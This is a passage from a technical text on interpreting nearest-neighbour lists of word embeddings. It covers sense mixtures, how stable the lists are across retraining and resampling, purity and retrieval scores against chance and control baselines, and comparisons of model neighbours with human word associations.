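Their argument starts from a simplified model of how text arises. Each point in a text has a topic, represented by a vector $c$, and a word $w$ with vector $v_w$ appears there with a probability proportional to $e^{c \cdot v_w}$. From this they derive that one can recover a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it over all its occurrences, then applying a linear transformation that is the same for every word. For "tie", the average over all occurrences combines the average for the clothing sense and the average for the sporting sense, weighted by how often each occurs. A linear transformation preserves weighted averages, so the vector for "tie" combines the vectors for its two senses with the same weights.

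The weights largely determine which senses appear in a neighbour list. Suppose the vectors for the two senses are at right angles and have length 1.

| Share of occurrences (clothing, match) | Vector for "tie" | Cosine with clothing sense | Cosine with match sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 60%, 40% | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 90%, 10% | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.11 |

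If the clothing and sports senses of "tie" each account for half of its uses, words like "trousers" and "goalless" could both be its neighbours, although they have nothing to do with each other. If the split is 90–10 in favour of clothing, clothing words would probably take all ten places in the list. Even a 60–40 split could leave out the sports sense if ten clothing words lie close to the direction of the clothing sense.

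Arora and colleagues tested the averaging formula by creating ambiguous words. They picked pairs of unrelated words and replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout the corpus. They trained a vector for the invented word, holding the vectors of unaffected words fixed, and compared it with the weighted average of the two original vectors. For GloVe, the cosine similarity between the trained vector and the weighted average had a mean of 0.91 with either 10 or 1,000 pairs. It was still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, when about 90% of the vocabulary had changed.

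Real words are harder to test because nobody has labelled the sense of every "tie" in Wikipedia. Arora and colleagues approximated each sense with a vector made from its WordNet definition and example sentences, and measured how close each word's vector came to some combination of its sense vectors. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76 for three types of word vector. This supports the formula less strongly, because the fit is looser and the test allows any weights, not just those the formula predicts.

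The senses can be partly recovered from the finished vectors. Arora and colleagues looked for about 2,000 directions such that every word's vector is close to a weighted sum of at most five of them. Each direction tends to correspond to a topic, which one can identify from its own nearest neighbours. These are the words nearest to the five directions for "tie":

| Direction | Nearest words |
|---|---|
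| 1 | trousers, blouse, waistcoat |
| 2 | season, teams, winning |
| 3 | scoreline, goalless, equaliser |
| 4 | wires, cables, wiring |
| 5 | operatic, soprano, mezzo |

The directions include ones for clothing and drawn matches. The opera words look like a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say that the last one or two directions for a word are often wrong. The method uses up to five directions whether or not the word has that many senses, so some only fit noise.

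They also tested the method on 200 ambiguous words. For each word, the program had to pick the true senses from a set of 20, most of which belonged to other words. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses, about as well as non-native English speakers did. A sense missing from the ten nearest neighbours may therefore still be present in the vector. Reading further down the list is the easiest way to look for it, and a decomposition like this one can find it when a more common sense fills the first hundred places.

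## Retraining to see which neighbours persist

"Spain" was the nearest neighbour of "france" in the 2008 list and was missing from the 2011 one. Changes like this can happen even between two training runs of the same model on the same text, because training involves many random choices. A neighbour that appears in only some runs is weak evidence about the word. The most direct way to find such neighbours is to train the model again and compare the lists.

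### Why two runs give different lists

Skip-gram starts from random vectors. During training it draws random negative samples and window widths, and it usually skips some occurrences of frequent words at random. The order of the text also matters, because the model updates its vectors as it processes the text and makes smaller updates towards the end. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, a thesis based on more than 10,000 trained models, notes that different starting values also give each run a different orientation. The coordinates of "france" therefore can't be compared directly between runs, but its neighbours can, because rotation does not affect them.

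Parallel computing is a less obvious cause of differences between runs. Regneri, Hoffmann and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Hypersensitive AI*, trained word2vec on clicks in an online shop, treating each product as a word and each visit as a sentence. Five runs on the same file shared an average of 75% of each product's five nearest neighbours. The differences came from the 30 threads that split the work. The threads update the same table without waiting for one another, so the result depends on which update arrives first. The random starting values, which the researchers first suspected, were not the cause, because Google's word2vec software uses the same ones every time.

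Training on a single thread with a fixed random seed makes the list of neighbours exactly repeatable, but no more trustworthy, because another seed would still have given another list. Rettenmeier argues that this replaces a random distortion with a fixed one and creates "a false sense of reliability".

Some methods need no random numbers. One is to compute a table of PMI values from the counts and compress it with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard calculation that finds the table's main components. The usual software for this still discards some co-occurrences at random, mainly those between distant words or involving very frequent ones. Hellrich, Kampe and Hahn (2018), in *The Influence of Down-Sampling Strategies on SVD Word Embedding Stability*, instead weighted each co-occurrence by its chance of being kept, so one with a 40% chance counts as 0.4. Ten runs on the same corpus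 then gave identical neighbours.

### Counting the shared neighbours

The stability of a word is the share of its neighbours that two separately trained sets of vectors have in common. If $N_A(w)$ and $N_B(w)$ are the word's neighbour lists in the two sets, each with $k$ words, then

$$\text{stability}(w) = \frac{|N_A(w) \cap N_B(w)|}{k}$$

The order within the lists does not matter. The 2008 and 2011 lists from Collobert and his colleagues give these overlaps:

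| Query | Neighbours in both lists | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| france | austria, germany, italy, sweden | 40% |
| jesus | christ, god | 20% |
| xbox | amiga, dreamcast, playstation, psNUMBER | 40% |
| reddish | bluish, brownish, greenish, greyish, silvery, whitish, yellowish | 70% |
| scratched | ripped, slashed, smashed | 30% |

Of the 50 neighbours, 20 (40%) persisted. Two lists of ten words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 30,000 would share 0.003 words on average, so the agreement is far from accidental. Randomness in training explains only part of the disagreement, because the later model also had a larger vocabulary, which gave every query more candidates, and it trained for longer on a different schedule.

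Except in the lists for "jesus", the neighbours mostly stayed in the same category after retraining, although the individual words changed. A reader could safely conclude from either list for "france" that the model groups France with other European countries, but not that it places Spain closest.

With more than two runs, stability is the average overlap over all pairs of runs. For *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times* and listed the ten nearest neighbours of "international" each time. The three pairs of lists share four, three and five words, so the stability is 40%. Only "metropolitan" and "national" are in all three lists, while words such as "reinstallation" and "glimmerglass", the name of an opera festival, appear in just one.

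Some papers instead report the Jaccard coefficient, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the lists. For two lists of ten that share four words, this is 4/16, or 0.25. Hellrich and colleagues apply it to nine lists at once, counting a word as shared only if it is in all nine. The three lists for "international" contain 20 distinct words, and two of these are in all three lists, so this stricter measure gives 2/20, or 0.10. The same lists can therefore have a stability of 40% or 0.10, depending on the definition.

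### Which words have stable neighbours

To find out what affects stability, Wendlandt and colleagues took the 2,521 words that occur in all of seven data sets: five sections of the *New York Times*, the five combined, and proceedings of the European Parliament. They trained vectors with word2vec, GloVe and PMI with SVD, using five vector lengths from 50 to 800 coordinates, and repeated each word2vec and GloVe setting five times. They then fitted a linear regression that used properties of the word, the data and the methods to predict a word's stability between any two sets of vectors.

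Vectors trained on the same kind of text agreed more than vectors trained on different kinds, and GloVe was the most stable method. Stability also varied by part of speech, averaging 47% for numerals, 30% for nouns and 22% for punctuation marks. The features with the largest weights described how early a word first appeared in the training text, and words that appeared earlier were more stable. Frequency made little difference once the other features were included.

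The regression explained only 30% of the variation in stability among words. Even the position of a word's first appearance added just one percentage point. The data sets were also small. The arts section has about 690,000 words, which helps explain the poor list for "international".

Pierrejean and Tanguy (2018), in *Predicting Word Embeddings Variability*, used three larger corpora of about 100 million words each: general British English, biology articles, and articles on language processing. They trained word2vec five times on each corpus and compared the 25 nearest neighbours of every word that occurred at least 100 times. On average, only 16% to 18% of a word's neighbours changed between two runs, but the figure for individual words ranged from 0% to 68%.

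Words from small, well-defined groups, such as family members and antibiotics, were among the most stable. Proper nouns, words with many senses and adjectives that can describe almost anything, such as "special" and "whole", tended to vary more. So did very rare and very common words. A regression on six properties of each word predicted up to 48% of the variation. The most useful property was the cosine between the word and its nearest neighbour, which one can compute from a single set of vectors. Words with a very close neighbour were usually more stable.

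Most of this research is on English. Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2020), in *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages*, studied Wikipedia in 40 languages and the Bible in 97. For Wikipedia, they trained GloVe on five samples of 100,000 sentences per language, including words that occurred as few as five times. Average stability was very low, from 0.58% for Korean to 2.46% for Vietnamese. Embeddings tended to be less stable for languages that use many prefixes and suffixes, and for those with grammatical gender. Burdick and colleagues suggest that this is because these languages have more forms of each word, which training may not handle consistently.

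Their regression fitted the 37 languages almost perfectly, but it had many more features than languages. When they predicted each language from the others, the average error was 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.86 for guessing the mean. The difference was not quite statistically significant, so the link with grammar is plausible but not established.

### Near ties and what overlap measures

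Much of the instability comes from near ties. In two word2vec runs on English Wikipedia, Rettenmeier found that the lists of the ten nearest neighbours of "momentum" shared eight words. "Angular" fell from 9th to 11th place and "relativistic" from 10th to 16th, although their cosines with "momentum" fell by only 0.006 and 0.008. In the first run, the nine words from 7th to 15th place had cosines between 0.578 and 0.564, so a tiny change could reorder them.

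Across many runs, the cosine of a given pair of words roughly follows a normal distribution. For the neighbours of "momentum", its standard deviation is about 0.01. Suppose two words near tenth place have average cosines of 0.570 and 0.565, and their cosines vary independently. The difference between them has a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt{2}$, or 0.014, so the word with the lower average ranks higher in about 36% of runs. If the averages were 0.05 apart, this would happen about once in 5,000 runs. A group like the antibiotics is probably stable because its members are much closer to one another than to anything else.

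Rettenmeier considers this a flaw in overlap. He predicted how often each word would keep its nearest neighbour if all cosines varied equally, so that only the gaps between the candidates mattered. These predictions correlated with the observed overlaps at 0.968 or higher. Overlap is therefore a poor measure of how far a word's vector has moved, and he prefers to measure the typical change in its cosines with all other words. But overlap does measure whether the listed words would appear again, which matters to someone reading a list.

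The overlap of nearest neighbours also helps predict how much programs that use the vectors will change their output after retraining. In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020) trained vectors on copies of Wikipedia from 2017 and 2018, then used each set to train programs for other tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. They counted how many predictions changed. Overlap was one of the two best predictors of this number, ahead of a measure like the one Rettenmeier prefers.

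Training the vectors on 1% more text could change 15% of the predictions about whether a sentence was positive. Doubling the memory for each vector, by using more coordinates or greater precision, reduced the disagreement by 5% to 37%, but the benefit levelled off for large vectors. Programs that can adjust the vectors during their own training may be less affected. When Wendlandt and colleagues trained a program to label parts of speech, it changed the vectors of unstable words more than those of stable ones, which seemed to compensate for the instability.

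### Changing the documents

Retraining on resampled documents tests whether a list depends on a few particular documents, which retraining on the same text does not. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, treated the corpus as one sample of what its authors could have written. They used bootstrap sampling, which draws as many documents as the corpus contains, putting each one back after drawing it, so some documents appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. They trained 50 models this way for each of several methods and corpora, and compared them with models trained on the original documents in fixed or shuffled order.

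Resampling the documents increased the variation in cosine similarities for all four methods tested. The variation was greater with small corpora and long documents. For example, a defendant's name may occur many times in one court opinion and nowhere else, so a sample that omits that opinion also omits the name.

Their lists for "pregnancy" in the opinions of a US appeals court show how misleading a single run can be. One skip-gram run gives "viability", "abortion" and "fetus", which might lead a researcher to write about abortion law. Another gives "surgery", "incarceration" and "visit", which might lead to a paper about prisons instead. A third gives "abdomen", "stepfather" and "jaw". The seven printed lists contain 40 different words, and no word appears in all seven. On average, two lists share only 2.3 of their ten words.

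Hellrich and colleagues compared both kinds of variation on three corpora: recent American texts from a historical collection, news articles and Wikipedia. The table gives their strict version of the Jaccard coefficient for the ten nearest neighbours of the 1,000 most frequent words. In each pair of figures, the first is for retraining on the same documents and the second is for retraining on resampled ones.

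| Corpus | Words | Skip-gram | GloVe | PMI with SVD and fractional counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American texts | 28 million | 0.288, 0.091 | 0.808, 0.330 | 1.000, 0.329 |
| News | 550 million | 0.652, 0.452 | 0.679, 0.461 | 1.000, 0.635 |
| Wikipedia | 1.7 billion | 0.488, 0.501 | 0.666, 0.486 | 1.000, 0.651 |

The SVD method is perfectly stable on the same documents, but on resampled American texts its score falls to 0.329, about the same as GloVe's. Perfectly repeatable results can therefore still reflect an unrepresentative corpus. On the two larger corpora, however, SVD remains clearly more stable than the other methods.

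Randomly discarding co-occurrences also seems to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Antoniak and Mimno found PMI vectors the most variable of their four methods, whereas others found them very stable. Hellrich and colleagues point out that the software can either discard co-occurrences at random or keep them all.

### Larger corpora and newer methods

More text reduces instability but has not eliminated it. In the table above, every method is more stable on resampled Wikipedia than on the resampled American texts. But when skip-gram is retrained on the same documents each time, it is less stable on Wikipedia than on the news corpus, although Wikipedia is three times as large.

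Rettenmeier's experiments cover a wider range of sizes, from 48 million words of Hindi Wikipedia to 4.5 billion of English. Converting his measure into the typical change in a cosine between two runs gives these figures:

| Method and language | Same order | Shuffled documents | Resampled documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Hindi | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.068 |
| word2vec, English | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.058 |
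| fastText, Hindi | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.058 |
| fastText, English | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.048 |

The English corpus is more than 90 times as large, yet the typical change with resampled documents is only about one-sixth smaller. This comparison is rough because the languages also differ. For word2vec, resampling has a much larger effect than shuffling even in English. Hellrich and colleagues found that resampling made almost no difference for skip-gram on Wikipedia, but they tested only the 1,000 most frequent words, while Rettenmeier sampled the whole vocabulary, which consists mostly of rare words. He also found that resampling had a smaller effect on more frequent words for word2vec and GloVe. For fastText, the effect did not depend on frequency, perhaps because rare words share pieces with common ones.

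*The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) notes that in earlier research on word vectors, longer vectors made neighbours more stable, but the gains often levelled off at around 300 coordinates. Changing the method can improve stability more. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) compares ten models for each of several methods and finds that word2vec's neighbours vary, mainly within the first 20. The paper's own method, which builds vectors from groups of words in a co-occurrence network, has only one random step, and its neighbour lists stay similar across models even at 50 neighbours.

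These results leave open whether the token vectors of large language models are more stable. Testing this would require training the same large model several times, which is expensive. The tools used to inspect a finished model can also introduce randomness. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) trains a program to find groups of related tokens in the unembedding matrix of Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model. When two runs of the program agreed on which tokens belonged together, a third run recovered 72% to 75% of them. The language model was the same throughout, so the differences came from the analysis. Listing a token's nearest neighbours in a fixed matrix involves no such randomness.

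### A routine for testing a list

What to vary between training runs depends on the claim. Describing the neighbours in one set of vectors requires no retraining. For a claim about what a method learns from a given corpus, each run should use new random numbers and a new document order. For a claim about a language or a group of authors, each run should also resample the documents, especially if the corpus is small. Burdick and colleagues found that changing the random numbers often caused about as much variation as changing the sample of text, so changing only the random numbers is a useful fallback when a corpus is too small to divide. They also found that stability rises when samples share more sentences, so a report should state how much text the samples share.

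Five runs are a reasonable minimum. Rettenmeier recommends at least that many when reporting test scores, and five runs give ten pairs of lists to compare. Claims about a particular neighbour need more runs, because a word that makes the list in 80% of runs has a 33% chance of appearing in all five lists. That chance falls to 11% with ten runs and 1% with twenty.

It is more informative to count how many lists contain each neighbour than to report only the average overlap. Antoniak and Mimno print seven lists for "evolution", from GloVe models trained on resampled posts from a science forum. Counting the neighbours gives this table:

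| Number of lists | Neighbours of "evolution" |
|---|---|
| 7 | selection, natural, convergent, evolutionary |
| 6 | process, humans, darwinian |
| 5 | human, species |
| 4 | genetics |
| 3 | theory |
| 2 | nature, did |
| 1 | abiogenesis, creationism, favor |

A word that appears in $r$ of the lists is shared by $r(r-1)/2$ pairs of lists. Adding this up over all the words gives 160. There are 21 pairs, so the average pair shares 7.6 words out of ten, a stability of 76%. The counts also show that "natural" is a dependable neighbour and "creationism" is not, even though a single run could have listed either.

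Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging the cosines over many resampled runs to produce one final list. Averaging the coordinates instead works only if the runs are first rotated to line them up. Anyone reporting the list should give each neighbour's average cosine, the number of lists that contained it, the number of runs, what varied between them, the corpus size and the stability formula. They should also note whether the words that come and go belong to the same category as those that stay. A stable neighbour can still be misleading, because a hub or an effect of word frequency may recur in every run.

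People who download a model usually can't retrain it, but they can print the first 20 or 30 neighbours with their cosines and look for near ties around tenth place. If the cosines of the 9th and 16th neighbours differ by only 0.01, which words in that range made the top ten was probably close to arbitrary.

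## Scoring neighbours against categories, chance and controls

A list of neighbours that reappears after retraining can still mislead if someone chose the query because it gave a good list, or named the theme after seeing the words. A better test is to fix the queries and categories in advance, score every list the same way, and compare the scores with what the vectors could achieve without encoding any meaning.

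### Choosing the query words

Collobert and colleagues describe their 2011 queries as randomly chosen, but five of the six had already appeared in the 2008 paper. "France" is the 454th most common word in a vocabulary of 100,000, and a random draw of six would include a word at least that common only about 3% of the time. The six words are useful as illustrations because they cover a wide range of frequencies, but they are too few, and too likely to have been picked by hand, to show how good the model's neighbour lists usually are.

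A purely random draw has a different drawback, which is that it yields mostly rare words, because most words in a large vocabulary are rare. In *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015) instead drew ten words at random from each of ten broad WordNet categories (four of nouns, four of verbs, one of adjectives and one of adverbs). They balanced abstract categories against concrete ones. Exactly three of the ten words in each category occurred fewer than 2,500 times in the training text, so 30 of the 100 queries were rare words.

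The categories also need to be fixed before anyone reads the neighbour lists, because someone who has seen a list can choose a category that raises or lowers its score. The 2011 list for "france" contains nine European countries and "europe". It scores ten out of ten if the category is places, nine if it is countries, seven if it is members of the European Union and four if it is countries that border France.

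### Why readers find themes in any list

People are good at finding something a set of words has in common. Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, studied this with topic models, which group words that tend to occur in the same documents. They showed 36 people lists of 25 words and asked them to label each list and explain their reasoning. The participants tended to fix on a few salient words and then adjust their interpretation to fit the others.

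Background knowledge also affects the label. Hingmire and colleagues cite an earlier study that gave the label "Categorial Grammar" to a list that included "proof", "logic", "axioms" and "lambek", but neither "categorial" nor "grammar". A linguist may recognise "lambek" as Joachim Lambek, who worked on that kind of grammar, but most other readers would probably call the topic logic.

Readers can find patterns in random material. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Of the 29 sets drawn at random, both annotators found a pattern in 4, and only one annotator did in another 14. Some of these patterns may have been real, since certain topics were more common in the collections of text. Even so, a reader who sees only the interesting sets can't tell how often such patterns appear by chance.

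The same could happen with the poor neighbours of "france" from the network trained only on labelled text. They are "persuade", "faw", "blackstock", "giorgi" and "shaheed", which a reader determined to find a pattern could call surnames with one mistake. One safeguard is to mix real lists with random ones and have someone label them without knowing which are which. Another is to replace the reader's impression with a score.

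### Neighbour purity and partner retrieval

Neighbour purity is the average share of a word's neighbours that belong to the word's own category. Let $Q$ be the set of queries, $N_k(w)$ the $k$ nearest neighbours of $w$, and $c(w)$ its category. Then

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{w \in Q} \frac{|\{v \in N_k(w) : c(v) = c(w)\}|}{k}$$

If countries are the category, the 2011 list for "france" has a purity of 0.9. Small categories limit the score. A word in a category of five has only four possible matches, so its purity can't exceed 0.4 with ten neighbours.

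Partner retrieval is the share of queries whose designated partner is among the $k$ nearest neighbours. It suits relations between two particular words, such as a country and its capital. It matters which word is the query, because "berlin" can be among the ten nearest neighbours of "germany" while ten other German cities are closer to "berlin" than "germany" is.

Both measures are imprecise when there are few queries. If a model retrieves 60% of partners, the standard error for $n$ pairs is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / n}$, which is 6 percentage points with 60 pairs and 20 points with six. Six queries are therefore hardly enough to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one.

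The expected score for random neighbours depends on the number of candidates. If a category has $m$ words, including the query, out of a vocabulary of $n$, then

$$\text{chance purity} = \frac{m-1}{n-1}, \qquad \text{chance retrieval} = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

If 200 of the 100,000 words in the 2011 vocabulary are country names, a list of ten random words would contain 0.02 country names on average, or one per fifty lists. The list for "france" has nine, about 450 times as many.

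A purity of 0.3 would be remarkable with that vocabulary, but in a test with three equally large categories it would be slightly below the chance level of about 0.33. Comparing scores from different tests therefore requires knowing the chance level for each.

### Fairer baselines than random words

Random words are a weak baseline. Most of the 100,000 words are much rarer than "france", and many are verbs or adjectives. A model that only distinguished frequent proper nouns from other words would put many more countries in the list than chance would, even if it could not separate countries from cities or people.

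A fairer baseline draws words that resemble the query in such respects. Suppose that 600 proper nouns are about as common as "france" and that 60 of them are countries. Ten random words from this group would include one country on average, which is fifty times the earlier figure. Nine countries is still far above that average, but two would no longer be impressive.

Control words need to be matched for frequency because the vectors contain a good deal of information about it. Schnabel and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate frequent words from rare ones, using vectors scaled to length 1. It did better than guessing for all six methods they tested, and for GloVe it was nearly perfect when the cutoff was 1,000 occurrences or fewer. With vectors from Collobert and colleagues' method, the closer neighbours of a set of test words also tended to be more common than the distant ones.

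Part of speech matters because "-ed" verbs tend to have other "-ed" verbs as neighbours, whatever they mean. Spelling matters most for methods that process letters. An untrained copy of fastText is a useful baseline because it would already place "cat" near "cats", which share pieces. An untrained copy of skip-gram would only reproduce chance, so it is not a useful baseline. Training skip-gram on a shuffled corpus, as Valentini and colleagues did, is more informative because it shows how much word frequency alone can contribute to a score.

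A permutation test can build such matching into the comparison. The program leaves the vectors alone, shuffles the category labels among words of similar frequency or length, and computes the purity again. If $r$ of $R$ shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the $p$-value is

$$p = \frac{r+1}{R+1}$$

With 2,000 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 1/2001, or 0.0005.

### A test on written words in images

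*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) combined most of these controls. It tested whether a vision model trained only on images, without captions or labels, places written words near others with related meanings. Such a model sometimes encounters words on signs and packaging, but only as pixels. Similar spelling is therefore a serious rival explanation for why two words are close, since "torch" and "touch" look almost the same.

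Their vocabulary had 1,481 words and names and 80 invented words, which served as extra wrong answers. It included:

- 384 nouns, with 64 in each of six categories: animals, devices, food, people, plants and structures
- 192 brand names, with 32 in each of six industries, such as carmakers and video games
- 60 pairs of a country and its capital
- 150 triplets of a word, a synonym and a word that differs from it by one letter, such as "torch", "flashlight" and "touch"

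To get a vector for a word, Gjølbye and colleagues printed it on 96 photographs that contained no other text, varying the font, size, colour and position in the same way for every word. They made a control copy of each image in which a scrambled patch replaced the letters. The word's vector is the average difference between the model's outputs for the two versions, minus the average of these vectors over the whole vocabulary. The subtraction matters because that average accounted for a median of 88% of the vectors' mean squared length before subtraction, across the models tested.

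Several controls dealt with spelling. The researchers sorted the nouns and brands into four clusters by their letter sequences, with equal numbers from every category in each cluster. Each noun cluster, for example, had 16 animals and 16 plants, so a noun's cluster could not be used to predict its category. They also checked that related pairs shared hardly more letters than random pairs of the same length and removed pairs with a common root.

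The last control was an untrained vision network with random weights. Its vectors reflect only what words look like, so it shows what scores visual similarity alone can produce.

The three words nearest to "germany" were "berlin", "vienna" and "edelweiss" in DINOv3-H, the second-largest of Meta's DINOv3 image models, and "meatloaf", "gatorade" and "heineken" in DINOv2-G, from the previous generation. The table gives percentage scores over all the queries, with ten neighbours per word. Purity counts only neighbours from the same list of nouns or brands, while retrieval uses neighbours from the whole vocabulary.

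| Model | Noun purity | Brand purity | Capitals retrieved | Synonyms retrieved | One-letter changes retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.4 | 16.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Untrained network | 18.3 | 18.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 33.3 |
| DINOv2-B | 17.9 | 16.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2-L | 17.4 | 16.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 44.0 |
| DINOv2-G | 18.1 | 17.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 36.7 |
| DINOv3-B | 19.4 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.3 |
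| DINOv3-L | 22.3 | 23.5 | 11.7 | 1.3 | 82.0 |
| DINOv3-H | 26.9 | 35.1 | 60.0 | 6.0 | 60.7 |
| DINOv3-7B | 30.8 | 33.4 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 62.0 |
| CLIP-B (images with captions) | 29.7 | 34.3 | 55.0 | 20.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (text) | 71.1 | 74.3 | 96.7 | 74.0 | 24.0 |

The two largest DINOv3 models find the capital for 36 of the 60 countries, while no DINOv2 model finds more than one. These two DINOv3 models do about as well on capitals and categories as CLIP-B, which learned from images with captions. But the categories are much less distinct than in a text model. On average, about three of a noun's ten neighbours in DINOv3-7B belong to its category, compared with seven in Qwen3-8B and just under two in the untrained network.

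The untrained network scores above chance. It finds a third of the one-letter changes, because most of them leave the other letters in place. Its noun purity is also slightly above chance. When the researchers shuffled the category labels among words of similar length, only 77 of 2,000 shuffles scored as high ($p = 0.039$). The words in a category must therefore look slightly alike in ways that neither the spelling clusters nor the shuffling removed. Words for people, for instance, often end in "-er".

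DINOv3-B's noun purity of 19.4% is only 1.1 percentage points above the untrained network's, and the standard error of that difference is 1.6 points. Its $p$-value of 0.001 in the shuffling test is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned categories. For DINOv3-7B, the difference is 12.5 points with a standard error of 2.3, so visual form is a poor explanation for its result. Both DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B also stayed above the untrained network when only nouns from the query's own spelling cluster could count as neighbours.

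The untrained network is an imperfect match for the largest DINOv3 models because it was smaller. But size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because eight of the other trained image models, including some with a billion parameters or more, scored about the same as the untrained one. The shuffling preserved word length but not frequency, so frequency may have affected the purity scores.

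Gjølbye and colleagues also compared the vectors of 200 printed names, such as "tiger", with the average vectors for photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. In DINOv3-H, the matching object ranked first for more than half of the names. The alignment was almost as strong when they used only photographs without detectable text, so a resemblance between written words can't explain it.

Synonyms were much harder. Even DINOv3-7B placed the synonym closer than the one-letter change in only 17 of 150 triplets, compared with 124 for Qwen3-8B. A model can therefore group words by category even when its distances within a triplet depend mainly on how the words look.

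The controls do not show how the models learned these relations. DINOv3's training images came mainly from public Instagram posts. Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that the models may have connected written words with the objects around them, or with other words in the same image. The second possibility would resemble learning from co-occurrence in text.

### Asking people to choose between neighbours

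Fixed categories can't show whether "expertly" or "cleverly" is the better neighbour for "skillfully". Schnabel and colleagues asked native English speakers recruited online to judge such cases. They compared six methods, each of which learned vectors of 50 numbers from nearly the same version of Wikipedia. For each of the 100 queries, raters saw the word at the same position in each method's list of neighbours and picked the one most similar to the query. They did this for the 1st, 5th and 50th neighbours, with a median of seven raters per question.

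Three methods, including GloVe and the word2vec model that predicts a word from its surroundings, returned "expertly" for "skillfully". Collobert and colleagues' vectors returned "swiftly", and the other two methods returned "cleverly" and "pointedly". When several methods returned the same word, a vote for it counted for all of them. The raters did not know which method had produced which word.

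The word2vec design scored best overall, and vectors made by random projection, a crude way to compress co-occurrence counts, scored worst. This ranking agreed with the one from standard tests based on human ratings of word pairs. But the word2vec design's advantage was mainly in the first neighbour, and GloVe did better at the 50th. GloVe also did unusually badly on adverbs. A comparison that used only nouns, or only the nearest neighbour, could therefore have given different results.

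The votes show which method is better, but even the winning word may be a poor neighbour. Schnabel and colleagues also ran an intruder test. They showed people a query, its two nearest neighbours and an intruder, and asked which word did not belong. In one example, the words were "finally", "eventually", "immediately" and "put". The intruder came from beyond the first hundred neighbours and was about as common as the other three words, so people could not identify it by its frequency. Random guessing would find it 25% of the time.

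People did better than chance with all six methods, so even the crudest vectors had some coherent neighbourhoods. The ranking differed from that in the first experiment, where a method called TSCCA had clearly lost to word2vec in a direct comparison. Here the two did not differ significantly. This may be partly because each method supplied its own intruders. Schnabel and colleagues point out that a method could do well because its more distant neighbours are unusually bad.

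Hingmire and colleagues also object that finding the odd word in an intruder test shows that the other words have something in common, but not that people agree on what it is. In two lists of words about immigration from an earlier survey, the researchers' labels differed on whether offenders should go to prison before deportation. People could easily spot an intruder in either list, but that would not confirm the distinction between the labels.

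### Comparing neighbours with human associations

Collections of human word associations, like the one that Hill and colleagues used, do not measure similarity. Someone who hears "dog" may answer "leash" or "bark", so a model whose neighbours for "dog" are all animals could score badly against human associations while doing well on purity.

*Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?* compares models with human associations on five tasks. Static word vectors and the written answers of large language models matched human associations better overall than contextual vectors from models like BERT did. No approach came close to human performance on all five tasks.

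Most recent work compares people's answers with the words that language models generate, which may not match the nearest neighbours of the models' word vectors. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) describes earlier studies that found little overlap between human and model answers, and considerably more variety in the human ones. For *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), researchers built human and model networks of associations around personality, stereotypes and morality, and fewer than half of the words appeared in both.

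*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares neighbours using the words that people and models chose to complete sentences. The overlap between the human and model neighbourhoods increased only modestly with model size. But the vectors for both came from Pythia 2.8B, so the comparison is mainly about which words people and models chose in which sentences.

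Word vectors match human judgements better when the question is narrower. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models against human judgements of similarity within triplets of words. The internal vectors of even some small models reached the human level of agreement. A triplet is an easier test than a neighbour list because the right answer does not have to outrank a whole vocabulary, including hubs and rare words.

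A model's own associations may not match its vectors either. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 5,000 common nouns. In one task, a model chose the two words most related to a noun from 16 candidates. In the other, it produced five associations freely. The researchers treated two nouns as similar if they led to similar answers, then compared the resulting neighbours with those from the model's contextual vectors.

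| Source of the other neighbours | Overlap with 5 neighbours | Overlap with 200 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.1% | 4% |
| The model's choices from 16 candidates | 20% | 29% |
| fastText vectors | 15% | 21% |
| Other language models' vectors | 51% | 56% |

With free associations, the overlap was highest for five neighbours, at 18%. Open answers range over many more words, so two related nouns often share few answers, which makes their similarity harder to measure.

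Relative to chance, the overlap with the model's own choices falls as the lists grow, although the raw overlap in the table rises from 20% to 29%. Two random lists of five from 5,000 nouns share 0.1% of their words on average, while two random lists of 200 share 4%. The overlap is therefore about 200 times chance for the short lists and about seven times chance for the long ones.

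## Inspecting the token vectors of large language models

A transformer's embedding matrix holds a static vector for each token in the vocabulary, and its unembedding matrix holds another. Each layer in between produces a contextual vector for every occurrence of a token. One can list the nearest neighbours of any of these vectors, but the lists mean different things.

### Input rows and output rows

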